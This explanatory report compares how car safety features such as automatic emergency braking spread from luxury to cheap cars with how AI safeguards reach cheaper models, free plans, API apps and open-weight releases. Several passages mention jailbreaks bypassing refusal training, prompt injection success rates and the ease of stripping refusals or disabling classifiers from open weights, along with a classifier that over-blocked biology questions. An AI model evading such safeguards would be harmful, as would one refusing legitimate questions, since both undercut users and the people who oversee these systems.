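# Do AI safety measures spread from premium products to cheap ones? A comparison with car safety features

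## What does it mean for a safety measure to reach cheap products?

Carmakers have usually fitted new safety features to expensive models first and to cheap ones years later. A typical example is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. AEB arrived in the 2006 model year, and collision-avoidance systems of this type began on a small number of luxury cars, according to *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024), a bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which US insurers fund. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a press release of November 2026, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, calls AEB "standard on almost all light-duty vehicles". A cheap new car in the United States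 will therefore almost certainly have it, but an old car probably won't. HLDI estimated that 28% of registered vehicles had AEB in 2023.

The companies that develop AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also sell products at a range of prices. They equip these products with safeguards, meaning any measures that lower the chance that a product causes harm. It is an open question whether safeguards spread from expensive models to cheap ones the way brakes did.

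One AI safety measure is the classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. A classifier is a separate program that checks requests, answers or the model's internal activity and blocks what it classifies as harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one used with Claude Fable 5, a premium model from the US developer. When a user asks for something inside the guarded area of biology, the classifier flags the request and the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports filters against biological misuse on every model it released that September and October, including the small, fast Haiku 5.5. A year earlier, Haiku 4.5 came out under a lighter safety standard than the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, as Neowin's *Anthropic unveils Claude Haiku 4.5 as its fastest, cheapest and safest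 model* reported. People who download a model and run it on their own machines have no such classifier unless they install one.

"Cheap AI product" covers several different things, and a safeguard that reaches one of them may have no way of reaching another. The spread of AI safeguards may therefore not be just a faster version of what happened with car safety features, with a few products lagging behind.

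### Five kinds of cheap AI product

The closest AI equivalent to a base-trim car is a developer's cheaper tier, a smaller, faster, lower-priced model sold alongside its flagship, which is its most capable and usually most expensive model on general sale. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, ten times the launch price of Haiku 4.5 given in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts entry-level Claude Haiku 4.5 hybrid reasoning model* (2025). OpenAI sells its GPT-5.6 family in three sizes: the flagship Sol, the lower-cost Terra and the still cheaper Luna. Ways to make a model cheap to run include distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and quantization, which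 stores a model's parameters, the numbers set by training, at lower precision.

Users on a free plan often get a cheaper tier without having chosen it. Anthropic offered Haiku 4.5 this way, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic is giving away its powerful Claude Haiku 4.5 AI for free*. Free accounts also have no payment card attached, so the provider has less information to identify who is behind a suspicious request.

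Cheaper tiers and free plans normally use hosted models, which run only on computers the provider controls. The provider can filter a hosted model, monitor it and replace it overnight, while a carmaker can rarely do the equivalent to a car it has already sold. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI began replacing its GPT-5.5 Instant model with new versions of Sol and Luna, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states that the new versions have the same set of safeguards as the July release.

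All the same measures are technically possible on a rival's lower-priced hosted model, but a different company decides whether to use them. Anthropic's classifiers protect Anthropic's models, so a competitor that wants a classifier has to build, buy or adapt one, and then pay to run it.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (also called weights), so anyone can download, run and alter it. The user pays only for computing. These models can be both popular and capable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had more than 3 million downloads a month from a single site. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* placed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind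 GPT-5.5, which OpenAI keeps on its own servers.

Companies also build low-cost apps and devices on other companies' models. A firm that sells a homework helper or a talking toy rarely trains its own model, but it can rent one through an API (application programming interface), which lets software send requests to a hosted model. The buyer may not know which model is inside. Only some of the developer's safeguards carry over. Anthropic found, for example, that Opus 5.5 was more inclined than Opus 5 to comment on users' figures when they shared photographs of their bodies. On Anthropic's own website, claude.ai, a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) reduced the problem. A firm that builds on the API starts without those instructions and has to write its own.

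### Where each safeguard sits

Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests, so this protection is present wherever the model runs. But jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent, can bypass it. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests. The later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

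Developers therefore put classifiers around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model family, describes two that run on Sol, Terra and Luna alike. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of harm, if any, the answer falls into, and blocks high-risk answers. On test cases chosen to be difficult, the pair caught 94.8% of the biological material and 80.6% of the cyber material. OpenAI has also added activation classifiers, which track the numerical activity inside the model as it writes an answer and can pause the answer for a check. These need separate training for each model, and at launch OpenAI fitted them to Sol and Terra but not to Luna.

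OpenAI also monitors accounts for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal, and it may restrict, suspend or ban an account that passes set risk levels. This is harder with apps built on the API, where thousands of people's requests can arrive under one customer's name. The app's maker can attach a "safety identifier" to each request so that OpenAI can act against one user without affecting the rest. The system card presents this step as optional.

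Identity-checked access reserves the most sensitive abilities for people or organizations that have proved who they are. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic sells Fable to everyone with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and offers Mythos without those extras through trusted-access programs. Anthropic handles the newer Mythos 5.2 similarly, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as available to vetted organizations. Cars have no good parallel for this arrangement, in which the most exclusive version has lighter filters because vetting users provides some of the same protection.

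Classifiers, account monitoring and identity checks are part of the provider's service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets only the protections in the weights, which come from refusal training and from what the developer left out of the training data. A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such external tools "trivial" for a user to disable. Further training can also remove the refusals.

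### Three measures of spread

A claim that a feature "has reached cheap products" might be about what is on sale, what people use, or how well the feature works. For automatic emergency braking (AEB), the answers to these three questions are very different.

By 2023, AEB was standard on 78% of new vehicle series and optional on another 10%, according to HLDI, which counted each series equally regardless of sales. The 28% figure is for the registered fleet, meaning all vehicles licensed for the road, old and new. Age explains much of the gap. The average US passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council, which also cites a newer HLDI forecast that only 55% of registered vehicles will have AEB by 2029. Some buyers also decline AEB when it is optional. In 2023 it was standard on 20.6% of registered vehicles and optional on a further 15.7%, so an estimate of 28%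 equipped implies that slightly under half of the vehicles with the option had it installed.

For AI, the equivalent of a safety feature's share of the car fleet is the share of conversations and automated tasks that a safeguard covers. A provider can calculate this share for its hosted models from its own logs. Open-weight models have no registry, and Casper and colleagues list tracking their spread and use among the field's unsolved problems.

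Average coverage can also overstate protection against deliberate harm. Hardly anyone chooses a car without automatic emergency braking (AEB) in order to hit a pedestrian, so each additional car that has it removes roughly its share of the danger. But a person who wants help with a weapon can look for a model that has no classifier, so covering 95% of all use could give much less than 95% of the protection that full coverage would. The comparison with cars holds up better for accidental harm, such as bad advice to someone in distress.

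Performance is the measure people most easily forget. The industry's own minimum standard required an AEB system to take at least 10 mph off the car's speed in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or 5 mph in both. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's parent organization, describes this standard and adds that many current systems do far better. Not all systems do, however. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reported that 22 of 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating in a tougher test, and Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) cites research showing that braking for pedestrians at night still varies significantly between models.

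AI safeguards vary at least as much. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from 10 developers. The least cautious model refused under 10% of dangerous biology questions and the most cautious refused almost all of them, while the best open-weight model refused less than half. Safeguards also differ between models from the same company. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as using websites) will read, to turn the agent against its user. On one benchmark, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 7.1% of the time against Anthropic's cheaper model, Haiku 5.5, and 1.0% of the time against Opus 5.5, without any of the company's extra protections.

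A safeguard can also fail by activating when it shouldn't. NHTSA is asking for data on cars that brake for no reason. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, then retrained it and cut these blocks by about 85%.

### The market, a promise or a law

A feature can spread through the market because buyers want it or because a group whose advice they follow rewards it. IIHS credits its tougher crash-prevention test with pushing carmakers to improve their systems, which no law required them to do.

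A safety measure can spread through a voluntary commitment, a public promise by companies to fit it, with no legal penalty for failing to. In 2016, twenty carmakers promised to put automatic emergency braking on at least 95% of their US vehicles up to 8,500 pounds by 2023, and up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety announced on December 2, 2026 that they had met the last of these goals. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, says that leading developers have committed to researching, implementing, validating and sharing safeguards against misuse. That commitment is much looser than one with a percentage, a deadline and a test result that outsiders can check.

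Some developers hold themselves to stricter rules through their own policies, which require stronger safeguards when a model's dangerous abilities reach set levels, called capability thresholds. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applies the filters to that model. The decision depends on capability rather than price, so a cheap model gets the safeguard once it is capable enough to need it. Brakes reached small cars through a different mechanism.

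The remaining route is a mandate, a legal requirement that every product of a given kind carry the measure. The US rule on AEB, in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), covers all new light vehicles. Carmakers have until 2029 to comply, and NHTSA has proposed extending the deadline to 2031. The rule classifies vehicles by weight, whereas several AI laws classify models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, which tends to be low for small, cheap models.

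Which route can work depends a good deal on who benefits. The external benefit of a safety measure is the part that goes to people other than the buyer. AEB protects the people in the car, but also pedestrians and the driver in front. IIHS's president, David Harkey, argued that heavier vehicles especially need it "because of the danger they pose to other road users". Almost all of a biology classifier's benefit is external. It does nothing for honest customers and occasionally blocks their questions, and dishonest customers would rather not have it. Resistance to prompt injection, by contrast, mostly protects the user whose email and files the agent can open. A customer choosing between two cheap models therefore has good reason to pay a little more for that resistance, but hardly any reason to pay more for the classifier.

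## How long did car safety features take to reach cheap cars?

In the United States, electronic stability control, rear cameras and automatic emergency braking (AEB) each took 16 or 17 years to spread from the first cars that had them to nearly every new car. It takes about two more decades for most registered cars to have them. These figures come from a series of studies that the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) began in 2012 and has updated many times.

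### How HLDI tracks a feature

For each model year, HLDI lists vehicle series, such as the Honda Accord, and records whether each safety feature was standard, optional or unavailable on each series. It then matches the list to registration data, which show how many vehicles of each series and model year are still on the road.

To predict how features will spread, HLDI builds a hypothetical future fleet. In the 2012 study, it assumed that 10 million new vehicles would join the fleet every year and that owners would scrap vehicles of each age at the same rate as in the past. It fitted a curve to each feature's growth so far and extended it to 2050. Where a federal rule already required stability control or a front airbag, HLDI set the share of vehicles with that feature at 100% from the model year of the requirement on.

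The early studies counted a vehicle if the feature was "available" on it, meaning standard or optional. HLDI's *Predicted availability and fitment of safety features on registered vehicles* (2017) and later studies also estimated how many vehicles had the feature installed, using vehicle identification numbers from about a dozen manufacturers. In 2016, automatic emergency braking (AEB) was available on 6% of registered vehicles but installed on only about 1%.

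Counting models can mislead even more. HLDI warns that new features usually appear first on luxury series, which sell in smaller numbers. If a market had two luxury series that sold 20,000 cars each and eight ordinary series that sold 200,000 each, a feature on both luxury series would be on 20% of models but only 2.4% of new cars. It would be on an even smaller share of all cars, because most of them are old. Stability control shows both effects. In 2000 it was standard on 10% of new series and optional on another 4%, but only about 1% of registered vehicles could have had it.

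An installed feature may also be switched off. *ADAS and Automated Driving* (Moore, 2025), a slide presentation from HLDI's parent organization, reports checks of cars at dealerships. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of cars in both 2018 and 2024. Lane departure systems were on in 51% of cars in 2018 and 87% in 2024.

### From luxury option to standard equipment

Rear cameras followed the typical path. They arrived in the 2002 model year, and five years later they were standard on 2% of new series and optional, at extra cost, on 14%. By 2011 they were optional on 53% of series and standard on 10%, and by 2016 those shares were 46% and 49%. A federal requirement for cameras took effect in May 2018, and HLDI found them standard on 98% of series in the 2023 model year.

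Automatic emergency braking (AEB) went through the same stages a few years later. In 2012 it was optional on 11% of vehicle series and standard on less than 1%. The optional share reached 38.5% in 2016, then fell as carmakers made it standard on most series.

Stability control mostly became standard without first being a common option. In 2010, it was standard on 91% of series and optional on 4%. Forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to an obstacle ahead but doesn't necessarily brake, spread little in the decade after its introduction in the 2000 model year. It was standard on only 1% of series in 2010. By 2023, forward warning or braking was standard on 79%.

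Some features don't spread steadily. Curve-adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering, were standard on 15% of vehicle series in 2015. The share then fell for several years and had only returned to 15% by 2023. HLDI suggests that ordinary LED headlights had become good enough to earn top ratings without the extra mechanism. A feature that starts on luxury cars may therefore never reach other cars, but this need not be a loss if something cheaper does the same job.

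The table below combines HLDI's 2012 and 2024 bulletins. For the first three features and all forecasts made in 2012, the figures are for vehicles on which the feature was available. The other figures are estimates for vehicles that have the feature installed.

| Feature | First model year | Share of registered vehicles | Year it reaches 95%, as forecast in 2012 | Year it reaches 95%, as forecast in 2024 |
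|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's front airbag | 1984 | 88% in 2010 | 2016 | – |
| Antilock brakes | 1985 | 88% in 2010 | 2015 | – |
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 80% in 2023 | 2029 | 2034 |
| Forward collision warning, with or without braking | 2000 | 32% in 2023 | 2049 | 2044 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 57% in 2023 | – | 2040 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% in 2023 | – | 2045 |

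For airbags and antilock brakes, the first model year is the year continuous sale began. Both had been sold earlier and then discontinued. Antilock brakes first appeared on the 1971 Chrysler Imperial, and General Motors put front airbags in a limited number of cars in the mid-1970s.

According to the National Safety Council, HLDI's May 2025 update predicts that by 2029, 78% of registered vehicles will have rear cameras and 59% will have front crash prevention.

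The last new vehicles to get a feature weren't always the cheapest. From 2013 to 2016, the only vehicles without standard stability control were pickups weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which the federal rule did not yet cover. Timing also depended on the manufacturer. CNN Business (2020) reported that AEB, once exclusive to high-end cars, was becoming common across the industry, but that General Motors and Fiat Chrysler badly trailed their rivals in making it standard.

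*Advanced Driver Assistance Systems in Top-Selling Vehicles in the United States* (Goddard, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) shows a similar divide. It covers 290 combinations of model and trim level (the equipment grade within a model) from ten large carmakers for the 2021 model year. All 20 pickup versions from foreign carmakers had automatic emergency braking (AEB), compared with 58% of the 31 from US carmakers. Vehicles from US carmakers cost more on average in this sample, about $44,000 against $36,000, so price alone can't explain which vehicles lacked AEB.

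### Why the whole fleet takes decades

Even a feature that becomes standard on every new car at once spreads slowly, because most cars on the road are not new. Suppose 10 million new cars join a fleet of 240 million each year and replace the same number of old ones. The feature's share of the fleet can grow each year by at most 10 million divided by 240 million, or about 4.2 percentage points. At that rate, it takes nearly 23 years to reach 95% of cars and 24 years to reach all of them.

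This simplified calculation assumes that every car leaving the fleet lacks the feature, but some newer cars crash early and some very old ones stay in use. The figure of 10 million annual sales is also low, because HLDI's average included 2009, when a recession reduced sales. At 12 million a year, about the 2007 level, replacement would take 20 years.

Still, the arithmetic fits the record fairly well. Stability control was available on 27% of registered vehicles in 2010. Growth of 4.2 percentage points a year would have brought it to about 81% in 2023. HLDI's figure for that year is 80%, though so close a match is partly luck.

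The same arithmetic explains most of HLDI's long forecasts. A federal rule required stability control on all light vehicles from September 2011, and HLDI expects it to reach 95% of the fleet in 2034. Rear cameras were required from May 2018 and are expected to reach 95% in 2040. For AEB, the main deadline in the carmakers' voluntary commitment was the production year starting in September 2022, and the forecast is 2045. The gap between deadline and forecast is 22 or 23 years for all three features. The total delay is therefore 16 or 17 years for a feature to spread across new cars, plus more than 20 for old cars to leave the road.

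Hosted AI models largely avoid the second part because the provider can change a model for all its users at once. Downloaded open-weight models don't avoid it, and may be worse than cars in this respect because copies of a file don't wear out as cars do.

HLDI has moved its 95% date for stability control back five years, from 2029 to 2034. The 2012 study assumed that owners would scrap cars at past rates, but the average age of a US passenger vehicle has since risen by 10.3% in ten years, according to the National Safety Council. This aging probably explains some of the delay, though HLDI's tests found that small changes in the scrapping rate made little difference to its results.

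The forecast for forward collision warning, by contrast, moved earlier, from 2049 to 2044, even though the newer forecast counts only vehicles with the feature installed. In 2012 HLDI had little data beyond ten years of almost no growth, which had left the feature available on just 1.1% of vehicles. HLDI also calculated that even if every new vehicle had come with the warning from the 2013 model year, it would have taken until 2034 to reach 95% of vehicles.

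HLDI also underestimated the early spread of AEB. In a 2017 study, it predicted that about 5% of registered vehicles would have AEB in 2021, but its 2022 bulletin put the figure for that year at 18%. Yet in both 2017 and 2024, HLDI forecast that AEB would reach 95% of vehicles in 2045. Carmakers fitted AEB faster than expected, which put millions more equipped cars on the road in the early 2020s but did very little to speed up the retirement of the last old cars. Early action therefore matters a great deal for the number of crashes in those years, and a comparison of end dates alone would miss this.

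### Paying extra for safety

Buyers of ordinary new cars may have to pay extra for a feature long after it is no longer rare. Carmakers often sell options in packages or reserve them for higher trim levels. *A High Price on Safety* (2020), by the US product-testing organization Consumer Reports, used manufacturers' websites to find out how much more than the base price a buyer had to spend to get two features on each of the 15 top-selling models.

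The first was blind spot warning, which alerts drivers to vehicles beside them that their mirrors may not show. It was standard on the cheapest version of only three models and unavailable on one. On the other 11, the extra cost ranged from $590 to $12,285, with a median of $2,510. The highest figure was for the Ford F-150 pickup, which Consumer Reports had put at $15,805 until Ford corrected it.

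These sums are what a buyer had to spend to get a version with the feature. They are much more than the price of the sensors, and part of the money went on other equipment. The complaint was that someone who wanted only the warning had to buy that equipment too. Ethan Douglas, a policy analyst at the organization, accused many carmakers of "upselling on the basis of safety".

The results were much better for the second feature, AEB that also detects pedestrians, which was standard on 13 of the 15 models. The two exceptions were pickups. Ram didn't offer it on the 1500, and getting it on the Chevrolet Silverado 1500 added $16,735, or 60%, to the base price.

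Pedestrian detection had spread quickly just before this. In February 2019 it was standard on 38% of new models, and Consumer Reports and IIHS both announced that they would give pedestrian safety more weight in their ratings. It was standard on 61% of 2020 models. The ratings probably helped, but carmakers were already working towards their promise on AEB, and pedestrian detection is an addition to that system. We therefore can't tell from the timing how much of the increase the ratings caused.

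Goddard and colleagues tested the link between trim level and equipment more formally. All three features they studied were more likely on higher trims, but the link was far stronger for blind spot detection than for AEB or forward collision warning. Packages with one or more of the features cost between $750 and $2,295. Three years after its first study, Consumer Reports looked at heavier vehicles. *A Blind Spot in Safety* (Friedberg, 2023) found that blind spot warning was still an extra on several top-selling 2022 models weighing 4,000 pounds or more.

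The National Consumers League, a US advocacy group, is now campaigning against these packages. Its *Safety Is Not for Sale* (2026) argues that bundling safety systems with moonroofs, leather upholstery and heated seats makes those systems too expensive for many buyers. In March 2026 the group also sent Congress a letter comparing prices for individual models. To get blind spot warning on the 2025 Honda CR-V, a buyer had to move up one trim level, for $2,230, which also added a moonroof, heated front seats and larger wheels (National Consumers League, 2026).

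The League's own tables also show that many safety features have reached base models. The cheapest 2025 Toyota Corolla listed has blind spot monitoring, pedestrian detection and lane departure alerts, and the more expensive versions add no safety features. The cheapest Tesla Model Y has AEB and blind spot warning. The base Jeep Grand Cherokee has blind spot detection and forward collision warning. Only the top version, which costs $25,945 more, has a newer set of features, including drowsy driver detection and a system that helps prevent collisions at intersections.

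Carmakers still use bundled safety features to sell expensive versions, but they switch to newer features as older ones become standard. Sometimes the newer feature is a better form of one that cheaper versions may already have. On the 2026 Silverado, for example, the League lists "enhanced" AEB only for the High Country version, which costs $12,195 more than the LT. Someone who checked only whether a truck had AEB would miss this difference.

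IIHS is more optimistic about the cheap end of the market. In January 2026 its president wrote in *Sacrificing safety is not the way to make cars affordable* (Harkey, 2026) that the average new vehicle cost $50,000, but that buyers could get a car with proven safety technology for about half that. The base Mazda 3 cost $24,550 and came with AEB, pedestrian detection, and a system that warns of lane departures and helps to prevent them. Harkey named four other models with the same equipment, three of them with starting prices just under $30,000. All five had earned the institute's highest safety award.

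Harkey was answering people who blame safety equipment for high car prices, not the League, and the two positions are compatible. Harkey's list of standard features omits blind spot warning, the main item in the Consumer Reports studies. Five well-chosen models show that a cheap car can be well equipped, not that most are. Together with the League's tables, though, they make a good case that the basic crash-prevention features are no longer luxuries on new cars.

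Buyers seem to want these features. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that the League cites, 79% of people planning to buy a vehicle said that crash avoidance features such as AEB were at least somewhat important to their choice. This demand can give carmakers a reason to fit the features to more cars, but also a reason to reserve them for packages they can charge more for.

A bill before Congress, the *Safety is Not For Sale Act*, would limit the second strategy. Representative Frank Pallone introduced it in February 2026. According to the National Consumers League, it would require carmakers either to include an optional safety system in the base version or to sell it separately from non-safety equipment. The League also wants regulators to be able to seek up to $50,120 for each violation. Selling the warning system separately would let a CR-V buyer get it without the moonroof, but wouldn't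 guarantee that it was affordable.

### Who drives the older cars

For many households, a cheap car is a used one, and a used car's equipment depends heavily on its age. Lower-income households tend to have older vehicles. The review *Applying a Health Equity Lens to Work-Related Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that in 2017 vehicles averaged 12.5 years old in households earning $15,000 to $24,999 a year and 8.8 years old in those in the $100,000 bracket.

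*Vehicle safety characteristics in vulnerable driver populations* (2020) compared New Jersey drivers by age and by the income of the area where they lived. In every age group, drivers from richer areas had newer and safer vehicles. The difference was especially large for young drivers, whose vehicles had a median age of 11 years in the poorest areas and 6 in the richest. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, drivers from high-income neighborhoods were more likely to have side airbags, by 53% among young drivers and 35% among older drivers.

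The study also found that the youngest and oldest drivers were more likely than middle-aged ones to drive vehicles without stability control or side airbags. These drivers had the most to gain from the equipment because both groups are overrepresented in fatal crashes.

A five-year difference in car age can matter a lot while a safety feature is spreading. If the gap among young drivers in New Jersey were the same in 2026, their typical car would be a 2015 model in the poorest areas and a 2020 model in the richest. Automatic emergency braking was standard on 6% of vehicle series in 2015. By 2020, 61% of models came with a more advanced version that detects pedestrians.

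Higher prices for new cars can widen this gap. Harkey notes that high prices lead Americans to keep older vehicles longer, although he attributes those prices mainly to larger vehicles and convenience features. A household that drives 12-year-old cars couldn't count on having AEB until about 2034, roughly 28 years after it first appeared on luxury models.

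## What did car safety mandates add to what carmakers were already doing?

Stability control, rear cameras and automatic emergency braking (AEB) all became nearly universal on new US cars around the time a legal requirement or an industry promise fell due. Carmakers had already been adding all three features for years and would have continued without the deadlines. Going by NHTSA's forecasts, its rules on stability control and rear cameras added the features to roughly the last quarter of new vehicles. Its AEB rule, which hasn't taken effect yet, is meant to make AEB work better. It will add AEB to hardly any vehicles, because nearly all new ones already have some form of it.

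| Feature | First model year | US measure | Share of new vehicles before or without it | Share after | Estimated cost per vehicle | Estimated lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front airbags | Mid-1970s, then continuously from 1984 | 1991 law, all cars from model year 1998 | – | All cars | About $320 (1984) | 70,000 in total by the end of 2019 |
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 2007 rule, in full from September 2011 | 71% (forecast for 2011) | All light vehicles | $111 if the car has antilock brakes | 5,300 to 9,600 a year |
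| Rear camera | 2002 | 2014 rule, in full from May 2018 | 73% (forecast for 2018) | Standard on 98% of series in 2023 | $43 to $45 if the car has a screen, otherwise $132 to $142 | 58 to 69 a year |
| AEB at low speed | 2006 | 2016 promise, main deadline September 2022 | Standard on 6% of series in 2015 | About 90% in 2022 | – | – |
| AEB to a higher standard | – | 2024 rule, due in 2029 | Nearly all have some AEB | All light vehicles | $23 | At least 362 a year |

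NHTSA's yearly figures for stability control and cameras are estimates for when every vehicle on the road has the feature. They measure the full benefit of each technology, which is considerably larger than the benefit its mandate added.

### Airbags

NHTSA first proposed in 1969 that cars should protect their occupants automatically, because most Americans didn't wear seat belts. Carmakers fought the idea and successive administrations delayed it. A 1977 version of the rule let carmakers choose between airbags and seat belts that fastened themselves. Nearly all of them planned to use self-fastening belts that owners could easily detach. In 1981 NHTSA concluded that such belts might do little good and dropped the whole requirement.

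The insurer State Farm challenged that decision, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. The Court reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. The justices wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag and lost.

The government brought the requirement back in 1984, again with a choice of belts or airbags, and most carmakers again started with belts. Chrysler's chairman, Lee Iacocca, had been a prominent opponent of airbags, but by 1990 Chrysler was making driver's airbags standard on its US-built cars and advertising them heavily. Other carmakers followed. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags for both front seats, but most new cars already had them by the time the law applied to every new car, in the 1998 model year.

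The 1991 law therefore probably added little by itself. The 1984 rule may have done more, indirectly. It made carmakers pay for some kind of automatic protection, which reduced the extra cost of choosing an airbag, and drivers disliked the automatic belts. The clearest effect of the long dispute was to delay the spread of airbags. General Motors had sold cars with them in the mid-1970s, and Harkey estimates that front airbags had saved 70,000 lives by the end of 2019.

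### Stability control and rear cameras

When NHTSA wrote its 2007 rule on stability control, 29% of new light vehicles had the feature. Carmakers told the agency that they planned to reach 71% by the 2011 model year without a rule. The agency estimated that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year if every light vehicle had it. It attributed a little over a quarter of those, 1,547 to 2,534, to the rule rather than to what carmakers already planned.

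The figures for rear cameras are similar. NHTSA expected 73% of new vehicles to have cameras in 2018 even without a rule. It estimated that cameras would save 58 to 69 lives a year, and it attributed 13 to 15 of those to the rule.

The camera rule might have added far more if it had come sooner, because carmakers made cameras standard on many vehicles before the deadline. Congress ordered the rule in a 2008 act named after Cameron Gulbransen, a child who died when his father backed over him. The U.S. Department of Transportation first proposed that 10% of new vehicles comply by September 2012, 40% by September 2013 and all of them by September 2014. But NHTSA didn't issue the final rule until 2014, and it gave carmakers until May 2018 to comply. The share of vehicle series with a standard camera rose from 10% in 2011 to 46% in 2016.

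NHTSA also seems to have underestimated how well the cameras would work. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, backover crashes killed about 210 people a year, 31% of them children under five and 26% adults 70 or older. NHTSA expected cameras to prevent 58 to 69 of these deaths, or about 30%. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on New Study from NHTSA on Rearview Image Requirements* (2026) reports that a later NHTSA evaluation found that cameras prevent 65.2% of pedestrian backover crashes. Although crashes and deaths aren't directly comparable, the gap is large enough to suggest that the original estimate was too low.

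The rule also covers vehicles that carmakers had less reason to fit with cameras. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* applies to low-speed vehicles, even those without a significant blind zone, although their makers can petition for an exemption.

### The 2016 promise on automatic braking

In March 2016, IIHS and NHTSA announced that twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market would make AEB standard on virtually all new cars (IIHS, 2016). NHTSA (2016) estimated that this voluntary commitment would make AEB standard three years sooner than regulation would. IIHS calculated that the earlier rollout would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

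The carmakers reported their progress every year, so anyone could see which were behind. Toyota fitted AEB to 90% of the vehicles it built in the year to August 2018, General Motors to 24%, Kia to 13% and Ford to under 10%. NHTSA announced the next year that Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes had met their commitment three years early. Ford then rose quickly, reaching 65% one year and 91% the next, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*. By that second year, Kia had reached 75%, General Motors 47% and Fiat Chrysler only 14%. Expensive brands weren't always ahead of cheaper ones. Porsche was at 55%, well behind Kia.

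The terms let carmakers leave AEB off cars with manual gearboxes, which included some of the cheapest versions, until the 2024–25 production year. Subaru made AEB standard on every car with its automatic transmission but didn't offer it on manual ones. On three of its models the manual was standard, so a buyer who wanted AEB had to pay extra for the automatic.

Heavy pickups and vans were the last to get AEB. When IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* came out, General Motors had put AEB on 6% of its vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds, Stellantis (the successor to Fiat Chrysler) on 47% and Ford on 78%. The pledge set no separate target for this group. As IIHS explains, a company could have met it by equipping 95% of all its vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, even if many of the heaviest lacked AEB. Stellantis, the last company to finish, equipped all of its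 heavy vehicles built in the year to August 2026.

The promise was a success by the measure the carmakers had agreed to, but they may not have agreed to enough. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, predicted in the Associated Press' *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (2016) that the promise would save few if any lives because its performance standards were so low. NHTSA later conceded much of this in its 2024 rule, writing in the Federal Register that the vast majority of deaths, injuries and property damage occur in crashes above 25 mph, faster than any test in the promise.

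The promise also didn't require AEB to detect pedestrians, who had the most to gain from it. Between 2016 and 2019, the rear-end crashes that AEB might have affected killed an average of 394 people a year, while the front-end crashes with pedestrians that it might have affected killed an average of 2,642. Ditlow was talking about deaths, but the promise did better at reducing ordinary collisions. Harkey credits AEB with halving the rate of front-to-rear crashes.

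NHTSA's estimate of three years is hard to check, because nobody knows when a regulation would have arrived. The carmakers' commitment may have delayed one. Safety campaigners petitioned NHTSA for an AEB rule in early 2016. The agency rejected the petition a year later, citing the commitment, and began writing a rule only after Congress ordered one in 2021.

### The 2024 rule on automatic braking

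The 2024 rule requires a much better system. According to NHTSA, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also apply the brakes at up to 90 mph when a crash with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

About 90% of light vehicles built in 2022 had automatic emergency braking (AEB), but only about 65% of new vehicles could pass the tests in the government's rating program, which were easier than the new rule's requirements. So about a quarter of new vehicles had AEB that could not pass even the easier tests.

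NHTSA calculated costs and benefits against a baseline in which every new car already has some form of AEB, so all 362 lives saved would come from better AEB performance. Of those saved, 238 would be pedestrians and 124 would be people in vehicles.

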